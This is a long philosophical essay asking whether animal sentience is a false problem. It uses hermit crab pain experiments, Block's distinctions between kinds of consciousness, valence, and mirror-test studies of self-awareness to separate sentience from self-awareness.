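# Is Sentience a False Problem? Deflationary Views of Consciousness, and How Sentience Differs from Self-Awareness

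## What the question asks, and five ways a question can be false

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Most people think other humans and dogs are sentient, and few think bacteria are. Fish, crabs and insects are among the disputed cases. Biologists usually treat these cases as open questions of fact that more evidence about the animal could help answer. Some philosophers disagree. On a deflationary view of sentience, once we know the physical and functional facts about a creature, there is less left to discover about whether it is sentient than there seems to be. Some deflationists think the question is confused, some think it is only about how to use a word, and some think that in many cases it has no answer. Their opponents think that a crab in a pot of hot water either feels something or does not, even if no one can find out which.

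The hermit crab is a good test case for these views. Some of the best-known experiments on invertebrate pain used hermit crabs, and the results are suggestive but not decisive.

### The crab and the shock

Hermit crabs live in the empty shells of sea snails and carry them around. The common species *Pagurus bernhardus* prefers flat periwinkle shells to grey top shells. A crab without a shell is easy prey, so hermit crabs rarely leave their shells unless another is nearby.

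Elwood and Appel (2009), in *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. A later review by Elwood (2025), *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, reports that the crabs received ten one-second shocks of 8 volts at 20-second intervals, and that some were in the preferred kind of shell and some in the other. Only shocked crabs came out, and fewer came out of the preferred shells. Some of those that left then attacked the empty shell as crabs attack a rival's shell in a fight. Most crabs stayed in their shells. Twenty seconds after the last shock, the experimenters offered these crabs a new empty shell and compared them with crabs that had received no shock. The shocked crabs were more likely to approach the new shell and move in. They also reached it sooner and inspected it more briefly, with fewer probes of the claws into the opening.

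The design is meant to rule out a reflex. Many animals have nociceptors, receptors that respond to harmful stimuli, and these can trigger withdrawal without any feeling. A person's hand starts to leave a hot stove before the pain arrives. If crabs left their shells by this kind of reflex, the quality of the shell should make no difference. Elwood also reviews companion experiments. When Appel and Elwood raised the voltage step by step, crabs in the preferred shells stayed until it reached 17.7 volts on average, and crabs in the poorer shells until it reached 14.99. Another study raised the voltage to as much as 25 volts in water that carried different smells. With the smell of a predator, 41% of the crabs came out, compared with 80% with the smell of a harmless animal and 95% with no added smell. Shocked crabs were also still readier than others to change shells a full day later. Biologists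 call behaviour in which an animal balances one need against another a motivational trade-off.

Elwood claims only that the trade-offs are consistent with pain. They do refute the old view that crabs act only by fixed reflexes. But a brain can combine information without feeling anything, as the human brain does when it controls posture. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, list seven mechanisms that could produce a trade-off. Four involve feeling. The animal might, for instance, feel both the shock and the attraction of the good shell and act on the stronger feeling. In the other three, which involve no feeling, one unconscious state might suppress another, an unconscious reward signal might have trained a habit, or evolution might have built in a fixed rule. Some parasitic wasps seem to follow such a rule when they decide how long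 to keep laying eggs in one patch of hosts.

The comparison with the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* is awkward because this worm, with only 302 neurons, also makes trade-offs. It is more likely to cross a barrier of copper or fructose to reach a smell that usually means food when the smell is stronger and the barrier weaker. In some of these decisions, two sensory neurons send signals to a third, which in effect adds up the signals for and against crossing. The crab's behaviour is richer because it draws on the size, weight, fit and colour of shells, which the crab learns about by sight, touch and memory. Brown and Birch think this makes the crab's trade-offs better evidence than the worm's. They still call the evidence far from conclusive, partly because nobody has shown whether humans need conscious feeling to make such trade-offs.

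Evidence about the nervous system gives a similar picture. In *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) rated the evidence on eight criteria for pain. For the group that includes hermit crabs, they had high or very high confidence that three were met: nociceptors, brain regions that integrate information from several senses, and flexible protection of an injured part of the body. Their confidence was medium for the trade-offs and low for nerve pathways from the nociceptors to the integrating regions. Even the evidence for nociceptors was indirect, drawn from genes, behaviour and related animals, because direct recordings from nerves had not conclusively shown them. On their scale, these ratings amount to "substantial evidence", one step below the "strong evidence" they found for true crabs.

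These gaps could close. Suppose biologists traced every connection in the crab's nervous system and could predict from it, shock by shock, when the crab would leave its shell. It would still be hard to tell whether the shocks hurt. Something close to this has happened with the worm. Biologists have mapped its whole nervous system. Brown and Birch can describe the circuit it uses to make choices, yet they write that they cannot conclusively rule out its sentience. A wiring diagram is not a complete account of an animal, but it is hard to say what further fact about the worm's cells would settle whether it is sentient.

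### Feeling, experience and awareness of oneself

Part of the trouble may be that "sentience" has two senses, which Browning and Birch (2022) distinguish in *Animal sentience*. In the narrow sense, it is the capacity for experiences with valence, meaning experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, boredom, comfort and joy. In the broad sense, it is the capacity for any experience at all. A creature that experienced colours, but for which nothing ever felt good or bad, would be sentient only in the broad sense. Some sceptics have thought that insects might be like this. Ethics and animal welfare law are usually concerned with the narrow sense, which is what the word means when it stands alone.

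Philosophers usually call experience of any kind phenomenal consciousness. On the standard definition, from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on bats, a creature is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that creature. There is something it is like to taste coffee or to have a headache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a thermostat. Phenomenal consciousness differs from what Ned Block named access consciousness, which a state has when it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. The crab's memory of the shock clearly guides what it does next, but at first glance, whether the shock felt like anything seems to be a separate question.

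The biologist Marian Dawkins gives a related warning about valence. According to Browning and Birch, she argues that researchers too often infer that an animal feels an affective state, one that marks something as good or bad for it, merely from evidence that the animal is in that state. Browning and Birch accept that this inference fails, because some affect in humans seems to be unconscious. However, Brown and Birch note that researchers disagree on whether unconscious affect is possible at all.

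Self-awareness differs from sentience in being the capacity to represent oneself, one's body or one's mental states as one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* uses "self-consciousness" for the capacity to represent one's own mental states, and remarks that scientists commonly think they can test for it, though most do not think they can test for sentience. An animal in pain does not obviously need to notice that it is in pain, let alone think of itself as the one in pain. Crump and colleagues allow that a sentient being may be unable to reflect on its feelings. Other definitions of sentience include some awareness. Briffa (2022), in *When should we ascribe sentience to animals?*, objects that the lower grades of this awareness are hard to distinguish from gathering, processing and storing information, which most animals do and which need not involve sentience.

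### Why a full description might not be enough

Suppose the terms are clear and the question is about phenomenal consciousness. A neuroscientist can explain how the crab detects a shock, compares two shells, and keeps a memory for a day. Each of these is an explanation of how the nervous system performs a task. That seems to leave the question of why performing these tasks comes with any experience, which the philosopher David Chalmers named the "hard problem."

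In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. Its neurons fire as the person's do, and it winces and says that its tooth hurts, but it feels nothing. One can also imagine a zombie crab that leaves its shell at the same voltage as the real one. Crump and colleagues similarly concede that any pattern of behaviour, cognition and brain activity could conceivably occur without sentience.

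Chalmers and others turn the idea into an argument against physicalism, the view that everything is physical or that the physical facts fix everything else. The argument has three premises:

1. One can conceive of a zombie without contradiction.
2. Whatever one can conceive of in this way is possible.
3. If zombies are possible, the physical facts do not fix the facts about experience.

It follows that physicalism is false. Some physicalists reject the first premise because they think anyone who held all the workings of the brain in mind would see that nothing could be missing.

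Others grant that zombies are conceivable but reject the second premise. This view, called a posteriori physicalism, holds that conscious states exist and are physical or functional states, though no analysis of concepts shows this. Its proponents usually draw a comparison with water. Before modern chemistry, a person could conceive of water without conceiving of H2O, and could suppose without contradiction that water was something else, even though it was H2O. People learned that water is H2O through empirical discovery and could not have learned it by reflecting on the word "water".

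The identity of pain with a brain state still seems doubtful, although the identity of water with H2O stopped seeming doubtful long ago. The favoured explanation appeals to phenomenal concepts, which we use to think of an experience from the inside, as "this feeling". A person with toothache can think of her pain in this way without knowing what her neurons are doing, while a dentist thinks of the same pain as activity in certain nerves. These two ways of thinking share no content that would let us deduce one from the other, so a gap between them persists in thought even if both are about the same thing.

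Someone who wonders whether the shock hurts the crab is asking whether a concept she formed from her own pain applies to an animal with a very different brain. If physicalism is true, her pain is some physical or functional state, which can be described at many levels of detail. A rough description, such as a state that marks damage and shifts the animal's priorities, may also fit the crab, but a finer one in terms of human nerve cells and cortex will not. It is far from clear that her thought "this feeling" picks out one of these rather than the other.

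### Five charges

To call a question false is to say that nobody should try to answer it in its current form, since a question can't be true or false in the way a statement can. There are at least five reasons to call a question false, and they require different remedies.

A question can mix several questions together. Suppose two friends argue about which of two cities is bigger, when one has more inhabitants and the other covers more ground. They should ask about population and area separately, and each question will have a good answer. Block argues that talk of consciousness in general has this problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Kathleen Wilkes for the related doubt that the word's many uses belong to one coherent concept. This is the mildest of the charges, because someone who firmly believes there is a fact about the crab's pain can accept it and say that the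 question only seems hopeless because it mixes several questions.

A dispute can be merely verbal. People who disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich agree about the bread, the sausage and how to eat it, and differ only in how they use the word "sandwich". Once they notice this, they can drop the argument or settle on a usage. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes on animal suffering, sees disputes about which systems are conscious largely in this way, as disputes about what to count as consciousness. On this view, two biologists who agree about the crab's nerves and behaviour can disagree only about the word "pain".

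A question may be false because its words have no use in the setting where it is asked. Suppose someone who knows how "offside" works in football asks whether a tennis server was offside. Nothing in tennis counts as being offside or as not being offside. This differs from the hot dog case because the speakers can all use the word in the same way. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein, including Norman Malcolm and Peter Hacker, make this kind of objection to much philosophical talk of inner experience. They hold that people learn words for sensations together with public criteria for applying them, such as crying out or nursing a wound, and that the words lose their meaning in a question that sets all such criteria aside.

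A question can also presuppose something that does not exist. Suppose a traveller asks which platform the ten o'clock train leaves from when there is no ten o'clock train. A helpful person would tell the traveller that there is no such train. Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, who are illusionists, say something similar about phenomenal consciousness. They hold that experiences seem to have phenomenal properties but do not have them. If they are right, asking whether the crab's state has such a property makes the same kind of mistake, and one should ask instead what states the crab is actually in and what they do.

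Finally, the concept may not determine an answer for the case at hand. At twenty past nine on a summer evening, people may all know the exact angle of the sun below the horizon and use the word "night" in the same way, but that doesn't settle whether it is night yet. They could only stipulate an answer, as lawmakers do when they fix the hour for switching on headlights. Peter Carruthers and David Papineau conclude, for different reasons, that there is similarly no fact of the matter about consciousness in many animals.

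The charges differ most in what they imply about people. A philosopher who thinks the crab is a borderline case that the concept of sentience does not settle can still say that a human with a burnt hand is in pain, because a concept can be unclear in some cases and clear in others. An illusionist cannot exempt humans in this way, because on that view the properties the crab lacks are ones that nobody has. The illusionist must therefore explain what human pain is, and why it matters, before turning to the crab.

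### An unknown answer is still an answer

A question can be unanswerable without being false in any of these five ways. For example, it makes sense to ask how many people were standing on Westminster Bridge at noon on 3 May 1801, because there was a number, even though nobody recorded it and it is almost certainly lost for good.

Most of the biologists who have given up on certainty about crabs have this kind of ignorance in mind. Elwood (2025), in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, writes that we cannot know whether crustaceans feel pain, and says elsewhere that this is because nobody has access to an animal's private mind. His reason assumes that there may be a private mind to access. Nagel, too, took for granted that bats have experiences, and argued only that humans could not know what those experiences are like. Browning and Birch, who like Elwood and Nagel think the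 question is a good one, are more hopeful about answering it. They blame the present deadlock on how little anyone understands about consciousness, and think better methods from the study of human consciousness could break it.

The advice to give crabs the benefit of the doubt also assumes that the question of whether they are sentient has a true answer. Browning and Birch defend the advice by comparing risks. They cite an estimate that people farm at least 250 billion decapods a year, and argue that wrongly treating these animals as unfeeling would be far worse than regulating some businesses unnecessarily. This comparison takes for granted that one or the other would be a mistake.

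In the laboratory, a hidden fact and the absence of any fact can look alike, because a researcher who runs one more experiment may remain just as unsure in either case. The two cases differ in whether anything could have settled the question. A bystander who counted could have settled the question about the bridge. No observer could settle the one about the summer evening, because everyone has already seen all there is to see. Those who believe in a hidden fact about the crab will say that the crab's own experience settles the question, if the crab has any. A deflationist will ask what this claim adds to the description of the nerves and the behaviour.

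## Sentience, consciousness and self-awareness as separate capacities

The mildest of the five charges is that "Is the crab sentient?" mixes several questions together. Someone who answers no may mean that crabs feel nothing at all, that nothing feels bad to them, or that they have no sense of themselves. Each denial needs its own evidence, and an experiment that refutes one may not refute the others. Philosophers have distinguished these capacities in several ways, for different purposes, and their distinctions do not line up.

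### Three schemes and what they are for

Herbert Feigl spent his early career in the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who dismissed many traditional problems as confusions of language. He came to think that most puzzles about mind and body were not such confusions. In *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1958), he argued that a mental event and a brain event can be the same event described in two ways. In a postscript ten years later, he grouped the remaining difficulties under sentience, sapience and selfhood. Sentience is immediate experience, such as the look of red or the feeling of grief. Sapience covers thought, including the puzzle of how a thought can be about something. Selfhood covers the puzzle of how different experiences can all belong to one subject.

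Feigl wanted to isolate the part of the problem that makes physicalism hard to state. In 1954 he asked Albert Einstein whether a perfect physical picture of the universe would leave out the qualities of experience, which they both called "internal illumination". Einstein replied that without it the world would be nothing but a pile of dirt. Their exchange applies to all experience, not only to pleasant or unpleasant experience, so Feigl was using "sentience" in the broad sense.

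Jonathan Birch has revived the three names in his work on animals. In the Freethink interview *If we want artificial “superintelligence,” it may need to feel pain*, he describes them as layers, the first being raw experiences of the present moment. This suggests that an animal could have the first layer without the other two, which is the possibility that matters for crabs. Feigl (1981) was more cautious, writing in *Some crucial issues of mind-body monism* that the connections among the three make it hazardous to separate them, though he went on to discuss sentience alone.

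Ned Block (1995) drew his distinctions to expose a fallacy in an argument about blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field. When an experimenter makes them guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal, they often guess correctly. Yet a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Some researchers inferred that the function of consciousness is to make information available for action, since the patients have the information but are not conscious of it and fail to act. Block objected that the patients not only have no visual experience of the glass, but also cannot use the information about it in reasoning and deliberate action. This second deficit alone might explain why they fail to act.

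Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. He did not make availability for speech a requirement of access consciousness, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access consciousness. He also identified self-consciousness, which is having a concept of oneself and being able to think with it, and monitoring consciousness, which covers several ways a creature keeps track of its own mental states.

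Block used two cases to show that experience and access are different concepts. The first is an imagined patient with "superblindsight", who has learned to guess without prompting what is in his blind field. The knowledge that there is a line there comes to him, and he can reason from it, but he has no visual experience of the line. In the second, a person deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. According to Block, she experienced the noise all along, but it became available to her thinking only at noon. Both descriptions make sense, which is enough to show that the concepts differ, but neither case proves that experience and access ever occur separately. Superblindsight apparently does not exist, and someone could say that the drill noise was faintly available before noon, or that memory filled it in afterwards.

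The third scheme starts from grammar. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, note that people apply the word "conscious" to creatures, to creatures in relation to objects, and to mental states. A creature is conscious when it is awake and responsive, which biologists can explain by studying sleep, anaesthesia and coma. A creature is conscious *of* something when it perceives that thing or thinks of it as present. Explaining this means explaining how a perception or thought can have an object. Some mental states are conscious and others, such as subliminal perceptions, are not. Rosenthal and Weisberg think most theories of consciousness are about this last difference, and they separate the three uses so that nobody mistakes an explanation of being awake for an explanation of why some mental states are conscious. *Consciousness and the state/transitive/creature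 distinction* (1999), an essay in *Philosophical Psychology*, accepts the grammatical distinctions but denies that consciousness itself has a matching structure.

### One frog, two verdicts

These schemes overlap enough for Berger's *Kinds of Consciousness* to list seven kinds from the literature together. But the overlap is misleading, because philosophers using different schemes can agree about an animal and still give opposite answers.

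Suppose a frog is awake and watching a fly. For Rosenthal and Weisberg, the frog is conscious, and conscious of the fly, but they add that the mental states of frogs and lizards may never be conscious. The frog would then see the fly much as a person sees a word that flashes past too quickly to notice. Block's phenomenal consciousness is first a property of mental states, and a creature has it only by having at least one phenomenally conscious state. If the frog has none, there is nothing it is like to be the frog, however alert it is. Two philosophers can therefore agree about everything in the frog and still disagree about whether it is conscious, because they use the word differently.

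According to Block, phenomenal consciousness, like access consciousness, can be consciousness of things, so his two main kinds do not match the grammatical ones. The experience of seeing a square, for example, is phenomenal and is also an experience of something. An animal with brain damage might experience motion without being able to use the information at all.

Self-awareness is harder to separate from consciousness. Under Rosenthal's higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious when its owner is suitably aware of being in it, so every conscious pain involves some awareness of one's own mind. Block calls such awareness monitoring and distinguishes it from phenomenal consciousness. He writes that no one should deny that dogs and monkeys feel pain, even if they fail to recognise themselves in mirrors and have no concept of self. Kitcher replied in *Triangulating phenomenal consciousness*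 (1995) that phenomenal consciousness inevitably involves some sort of monitoring. The disagreement seems to be more than verbal, because it affects whether a creature without such monitoring could be in pain.

Block's referees disagreed about what "consciousness" means. One thought that only access should be called consciousness, while another could not see why access counted as consciousness at all. Block replied that everyone tends to use the word both ways without noticing, whichever use they officially prefer.

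### Three uses of "sentience"

Replacing "conscious" with "sentient" does not avoid the problem. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, finds that besides its broad and narrow meanings, "sentient" can also mean merely having senses, with or without experience.

Austen Clark's *A Theory of Sentience* (2000) uses the word in this third sense, for sensory capacities such as the way sight and touch pick out features at places around the body. Rosenthal and Weisberg use it similarly when they describe a conscious creature as awake and sentient, which they explain as awake and responsive to stimulation. Other uses are looser still. *The semantic indeterminacy of sentience* (2024), a review of Birch's recent book, mentions definitions on which any adaptive response is enough, so that even bacteria would count as sentient. Birch sets these definitions aside. In science fiction, the word often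 means intelligence or self-awareness, as Wikipedia's *Sentience* notes.

The same writer may use "sentience" in more than one sense. Richard Ryder, the animal rights campaigner who introduced the term "sentientism", treated "conscious" and "sentient" as equivalents, and in the same passage described pain and pleasure as the two poles of consciousness. Even Birch's description of sentience in the Freethink interview, which includes the senses along with the emotions, is wider than the narrow sense he and Browning set out in their work on animals. These differences don't cause much trouble in a discussion of dogs, which plainly have senses and which almost everyone thinks can suffer, but they do in a discussion of crabs, because the evidence for the different capacities is so uneven.

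### Experience without valence

Chalmers argues that a creature could have conscious experience without valence. His example is the philosophical Vulcan, named after the species in *Star Trek*. The Vulcans on television have feelings but control them, whereas a philosophical Vulcan consciously sees, thinks and acts but never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. It would not eat good food for enjoyment, but it might still try to advance science or help its family because it judges these things important.

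As far as Chalmers knows, no human is like this, but some people lack much of either good or bad feeling. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, cannot feel physical pain and has little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, though she has plenty of pleasant experiences. People with anhedonia, a condition associated with severe depression, lose much of their capacity for pleasure. These cases suggest that good and bad feeling can be lost separately, but they don't show that someone could lose both at once and keep the rest of their experience.

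An opponent may say that this could never happen because every experience has some valence, however slight. On this view, staring at a blank wall is a little dull, and seeing a familiar cup is a little reassuring. Chalmers replies that many everyday perceptions and thoughts seem to have no valence, or too little to matter. He adds that standard scientific models of affect allow for neutral states, and that a scale from bad to good must have a point in between.

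A neutral point on the scale of valence does not show that a being could have experiences without any capacity for valence. A person in a neutral mood can still have good and bad moods, just as a thermometer that reads zero is still measuring temperature, whereas a Vulcan lacks the capacity altogether. But if some of a person's experiences are neutral, then seeing a cup does not by its nature have to feel good or bad, so experience and valence are different concepts. Whether any nervous system could produce experiences without the machinery for valence remains an open question. Introspection cannot settle it, because everyone who introspects has that machinery.

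Some philosophers doubt that a Vulcan could want anything, because they think desiring something partly consists of feeling pleasure at getting it or at the prospect of getting it. Chalmers answers with the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's distinction between "wanting" and "liking". Neuroscientists who accept this distinction argue that the brain has different systems for motivation and pleasure, and that each can work without the other. If they are right, the willingness of an animal such as a crab to work for something is weaker evidence that it feels pleasure than it seems.

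In animals, however, Chalmers expects experience and valence to go together. He thinks that feelings of good and bad are among the most primitive forms of consciousness to evolve, and that all or most conscious creatures therefore have them. He finds it very plausible that if insects are conscious, they feel pain. The sceptics who suspected that insects might see colours without feeling anything good or bad would have to explain why insects evolved experiences but not the kind most obviously useful for survival. This isn't a proof, since the usefulness of a state does not show that the animal feels it.

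In a University of Cambridge news article, the philosopher Tom McClelland makes the same distinction by imagining self-driving cars that experience the road in front of them. He says that such cars would be "a huge deal", but that ethically it would not matter unless they also began to respond emotionally to their destinations. Schwitzgebel notes in *AI and Consciousness* that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues argued in 2017 that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious.

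Chalmers and McClelland seem to draw opposite lessons. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and that one should not kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human. He also considers people whose feelings are all very faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, he finds it hard to see how the tiny step from faint feelings to none could make such a large difference. If they matter only a fraction as much, then people with a narrow emotional range matter less than others, which he also finds monstrous. A defender of valence could accept the large difference by arguing that only a being with feelings, however faint, has anything at stake.

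But the Vulcan thinks and has projects, while the car, so far as McClelland describes it, only perceives. The car is more like an example from Declan Smithies, a philosopher who defends the moral importance of valence. He imagines a blob on the ocean floor whose only experiences are occasional ones of brightness, and he thinks nothing could make its life go better or worse. Chalmers is inclined to give the blob some moral standing but is unsure, and he attributes the Vulcan's moral standing to its conscious thought and agency. So the two philosophers may be closer than they seem on the value of perception alone. A crab that had experiences but no valence might be more like the blob than the Vulcan, depending on how much it can think.

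### Valence without experience

In the converse case, a state would mark something as good or bad for an animal and guide its behavior accordingly, while the animal felt nothing. If valence is by definition a quality of experience, it cannot be unfelt. But philosophers disagree about what that quality consists in, and on some accounts, what makes an experience feel good or bad could also occur in states that are not experienced.

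On one account, the pleasure of eating is simply a felt quality that can't be analysed further, so unfelt valence makes no sense. Peter Carruthers holds instead that the experience represents the food as good for the eater, without using concepts. Such a representation can be unconscious, so a person might unconsciously register the food as good while consciously disliking it. Colin Klein and others think valence is more like a command, roughly "more of this!" Whether an unconscious state could contain that command depends on what "this" refers to. If it refers to the experience itself, the command may require a conscious experience.

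Some of the dispute over unconscious affect is therefore about how to use the word "valence". One could apply it to the nematode's signals for and against crossing the copper barrier, or reserve it for feelings. The choice changes nothing about the worm, and no definition can settle whether the copper feels unpleasant to the worm.

### The crab question in five parts

With the capacities apart, "Is the crab sentient?" becomes at least five questions about what happens when the shock arrives.

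| Question | Capacity | Is it open to experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the crab detect the shock? | Sentience as sensing | Yes. Shocked crabs behave differently from the others. |
| 2. Can it use information about the shock in choosing what to do? | Access consciousness | Largely. The tests with better shells and predator smells bear on this. |
| 3. Does it represent itself, its body or its own states? | Self-awareness | In part, once one says which kind of representation is meant. |
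| 4. Is there anything it is like for the crab to receive the shock? | Phenomenal consciousness | Only with a further premise that links experience to behaviour or nerves. |
| 5. If so, does the experience feel bad? | Sentience | To a fair extent, given a yes to the fourth question. |

The second question is somewhat vague. Block requires *rational* control of action, and concedes that his concept of access is substantially indeterminate. Biologists may have to decide whether the worm's control of its actions is flexible enough to count as rational, or whether only the crab's is. This vagueness is harmless, because they can describe every grade of flexibility without deciding which grades count as rational. Carruthers says in *The Negative Semantic Argument* that being awake and being perceptually aware come in degrees, but that a state either is phenomenally conscious or is not. The fourth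 question therefore seems to need a yes-or-no answer, while the second does not.

The fifth question looks tractable once we set the fourth aside. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (McClelland 2024) treats it as a matter for research whether a system would have valenced experiences if it were conscious at all. If the crab does experience the shock, its trade-offs and its lasting readiness to change shells most naturally suggest that the experience is unpleasant. The shell experiments are therefore much better evidence on the fifth question than on the fourth. They are not conclusive on the fifth, because an animal with some experiences might still deal with shocks unconsciously.

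McClelland's agnosticism about machines helps to show what answering the fourth question would require. He starts from evidentialism, his name for the rule that a verdict on whether something is conscious should rest on solid scientific evidence, not on intuition or speculation. The evidence so far comes from conscious organisms. It may show which processes go with consciousness in them, but it does not show whether the same processes would be enough for consciousness in something that is not alive. People who think consciousness requires biology and those who think the right functions are enough both go beyond the evidence when they apply their views to machines. McClelland concludes that one should give no verdict on whether machines are conscious.

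McClelland does not extend this to animals, for which he thinks cautious assessments are possible. A researcher who generalizes from human brains to crabs is still comparing living things that have neurons and shared ancestors. But a crab's nervous system is very unlike a human's, so the researcher also needs the further premise required in the table, which here is a claim about which differences matter. On McClelland's view, even the question about machines is a good one, though nobody is in a position to answer it.

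Ambiguity explains much of the puzzle, but not all of it. People who agree on the facts about a frog can still disagree about whether it is conscious because they use the word differently. Ambiguity also explains why a test of self-recognition may provide no evidence about whether a shock hurts. But the fourth question remains after one has chosen a scheme and defined "sentience", and the answer to the fifth question depends on the fourth.

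Rosenthal and Weisberg call a concept of consciousness "inscrutable" if it rules out from the start any explanation in other terms, and they count Block's among these. They suspect that the fourth question seems to lie beyond science partly because philosophers have adopted a concept that excludes everything science could use to explain experience. They think zombie arguments do not justify the concept, since nobody can now imagine what a finished science of the brain would make obvious. Block admits that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity and can only point to it. He finds this no more embarrassing than philosophers' failure to give reductive definitions of anything else. Pointing may be enough for one's own toothache, but it is less clear how it helps with the crab, since nobody else can point to the crab's pain, if it has any.

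## Self-awareness, and whether feeling requires it

A hermit crab choosing a shell has to take account of its own size, because a shell that fits one crab will be too tight for a larger one. In a modest sense the crab represents itself, but this doesn't show that it can think about its own thoughts. People use "self-awareness" for both capacities and for several others. Newborn babies seem to lack the most demanding kinds, while some philosophers think every experience involves the most minimal kind. Anyone who asks whether a creature must be self-aware to feel pain therefore has to say which kind they mean.

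### Five kinds of self-awareness

The most basic kind of self-awareness is awareness of one's own body, including its position, its size and what it can do. The primatologist Frans de Waal (2019) points out in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* that a monkey must know whether a branch will carry its weight before it lands there. A fixed habit of avoiding thin branches might serve the monkey just as well, so tasks in which an animal's body gets in its way give better evidence. Rachel Dale and Joshua Plotnik taught elephants to pick up a stick and hand it to a person. They then tied the stick to a mat under the elephant's feet, so the elephant had to step off the mat before it could hand the stick over. The elephants stepped off much more often when the stick was attached to the mat than when the stick lay loose.

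Recognising one's own image is a further capacity, which psychologists test with mirrors and photographs. People can lose it and still be aware of their bodies. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito note in *The Mirror Test* that some people with Alzheimer's disease stop recognising themselves in mirrors. Such a person can still reach for an itch on her arm.

A creature may also monitor its own mental states. In an experiment published in 2001, Robert Hampton showed two rhesus monkeys a picture. After a delay, they could often choose between a memory test that could earn a good reward and a guaranteed but poorer reward. They did better on tests they chose than on tests they could not avoid, which suggests that they could tell whether they remembered the picture. A sceptic can reply that a faint memory might simply make a monkey less likely to choose the test, without the monkey representing the memory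 as faint.

Another form of self-awareness is a sense of one's own past and future. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide both worms, which rot, and peanuts, which keep. The birds looked first for worms after a few hours but for peanuts after five days, so they remembered what they had hidden, where and how long ago. This does not show that a jay remembers hiding the worm as something that happened to it. People can lose this sense of their own past and future almost completely. After a motorcycle accident, a Canadian man known to psychologists as K.C. could not recall a single event of his life or imagine what he might do the next day, but nobody thought he had lost the capacity to feel pain.

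The philosopher Dan Zahavi argues that all experience involves a much weaker kind of self-awareness. A person who tastes coffee is usually not thinking about herself, but Zahavi holds that the taste is present to her in a way it is to nobody else, and that this "for me" quality is already a minimal awareness of self. Shani (2014), in *Knowing How it Feels*, credits Joseph Levine with a similar distinction between what an experience is like and its being like that for someone. On Zahavi's view, anything that revealed an experience would also reveal this quality, so no experiment on animals could detect it separately. The only independent evidence would come from people who described experiences without it. If Zahavi is right, feeling does require self-awareness, but a crab that can feel would need no extra ability to be self-aware in this sense. A critic may suspect that "for me" means only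 that every experience belongs to somebody, which few people would deny.

### The mirror test

In 1970 the American psychologist Gordon Gallup devised the best-known test of self-recognition. He kept young, wild-born chimpanzees one at a time in a small cage with a full-length mirror for ten days. At first they threatened and called to the reflection as if it were another chimpanzee. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to pick food from their teeth and groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see.

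Gallup doubted that other scientists would trust his reading of this behaviour, so he added a stricter test. He anaesthetised each chimpanzee, took the mirror away, and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. The dye had no smell, and he had tried it on his own skin to make sure he couldn't feel it. After waking, the chimpanzees rarely touched the marks. When he brought the mirror back, they touched the marks more than 25 times as often, and some smelled their fingers afterwards. Chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror did not touch the marks. Monkeys of three species also failed, even after three weeks with a mirror, and one macaque later failed after more than 2,400 hours.

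Cecilia Heyes objected in 1994 that the chimpanzees might have touched their faces more because the anaesthetic was wearing off. Gallup and colleagues reply that this would produce a gradual rise in touches all over the face. In a later experiment by Daniel Povinelli and others, chimpanzees touched the marked eyebrow and ear and largely ignored the unmarked ones. They did this soon after the mirror appeared and then lost interest. Heyes's explanation does not seem to explain these results.

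It is much less clear what passing the mirror test shows. Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror* quotes Gallup's original claim to have given "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept" in a non-human animal. He and his colleagues argue that an animal could not work out whose reflection it was seeing unless it already had a sense of self. They also think that a self-aware animal can use its own experience to infer what others feel and want, and they cite studies in which toddlers who recognised themselves were more likely to comfort a mother who pretended to be upset. However, toddlers gain many abilities at about the same age, so recognising themselves and comforting others could develop together without either depending on the other.

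The chimpanzee may simply learn that the image moves when its body moves, and use the image to get information about its body. This would require bodily awareness and some skill with mirrors, but no thoughts about its own mind. Failing the test is even harder to interpret, because an animal may not care about paint, may avoid staring at what looks like a stranger, or may rely more on smell than sight. De Waal reports that capuchin monkeys, which fail the test, still treat their reflections differently from strangers. Females made about 38 times as much eye contact with the mirror image as with an unfamiliar monkey.

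The mirror test is even less relevant to pain. *Self-Recognition in Primates*, which Gallup published seven years after his first experiment, distinguished having an experience from being aware of having it, and proposed using mirrors to study that awareness.

### A fish at the mirror

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off the skin of larger fish. In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019) gave ten wrasse a mirror. Seven attacked it at first but had stopped by the seventh day. Meanwhile, the fish behaved in ways wrasse normally do not, such as swimming upside down near the glass. The experimenters then injected a small brown mark, about the size and colour of a parasite, under the skin of eight fish. Four had the mark on the throat, where they could see it only in the mirror.

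A wrasse has no hands, but fish often scrape themselves on rocks or sand to remove parasites. Three of the four throat-marked fish scraped their throats, 37 times in total. None did so when the mark was transparent, or when it was brown but a sheet covered the mirror. The experimenters left out the fish with marks on the head because some had scraped their faces before getting the coloured mark.

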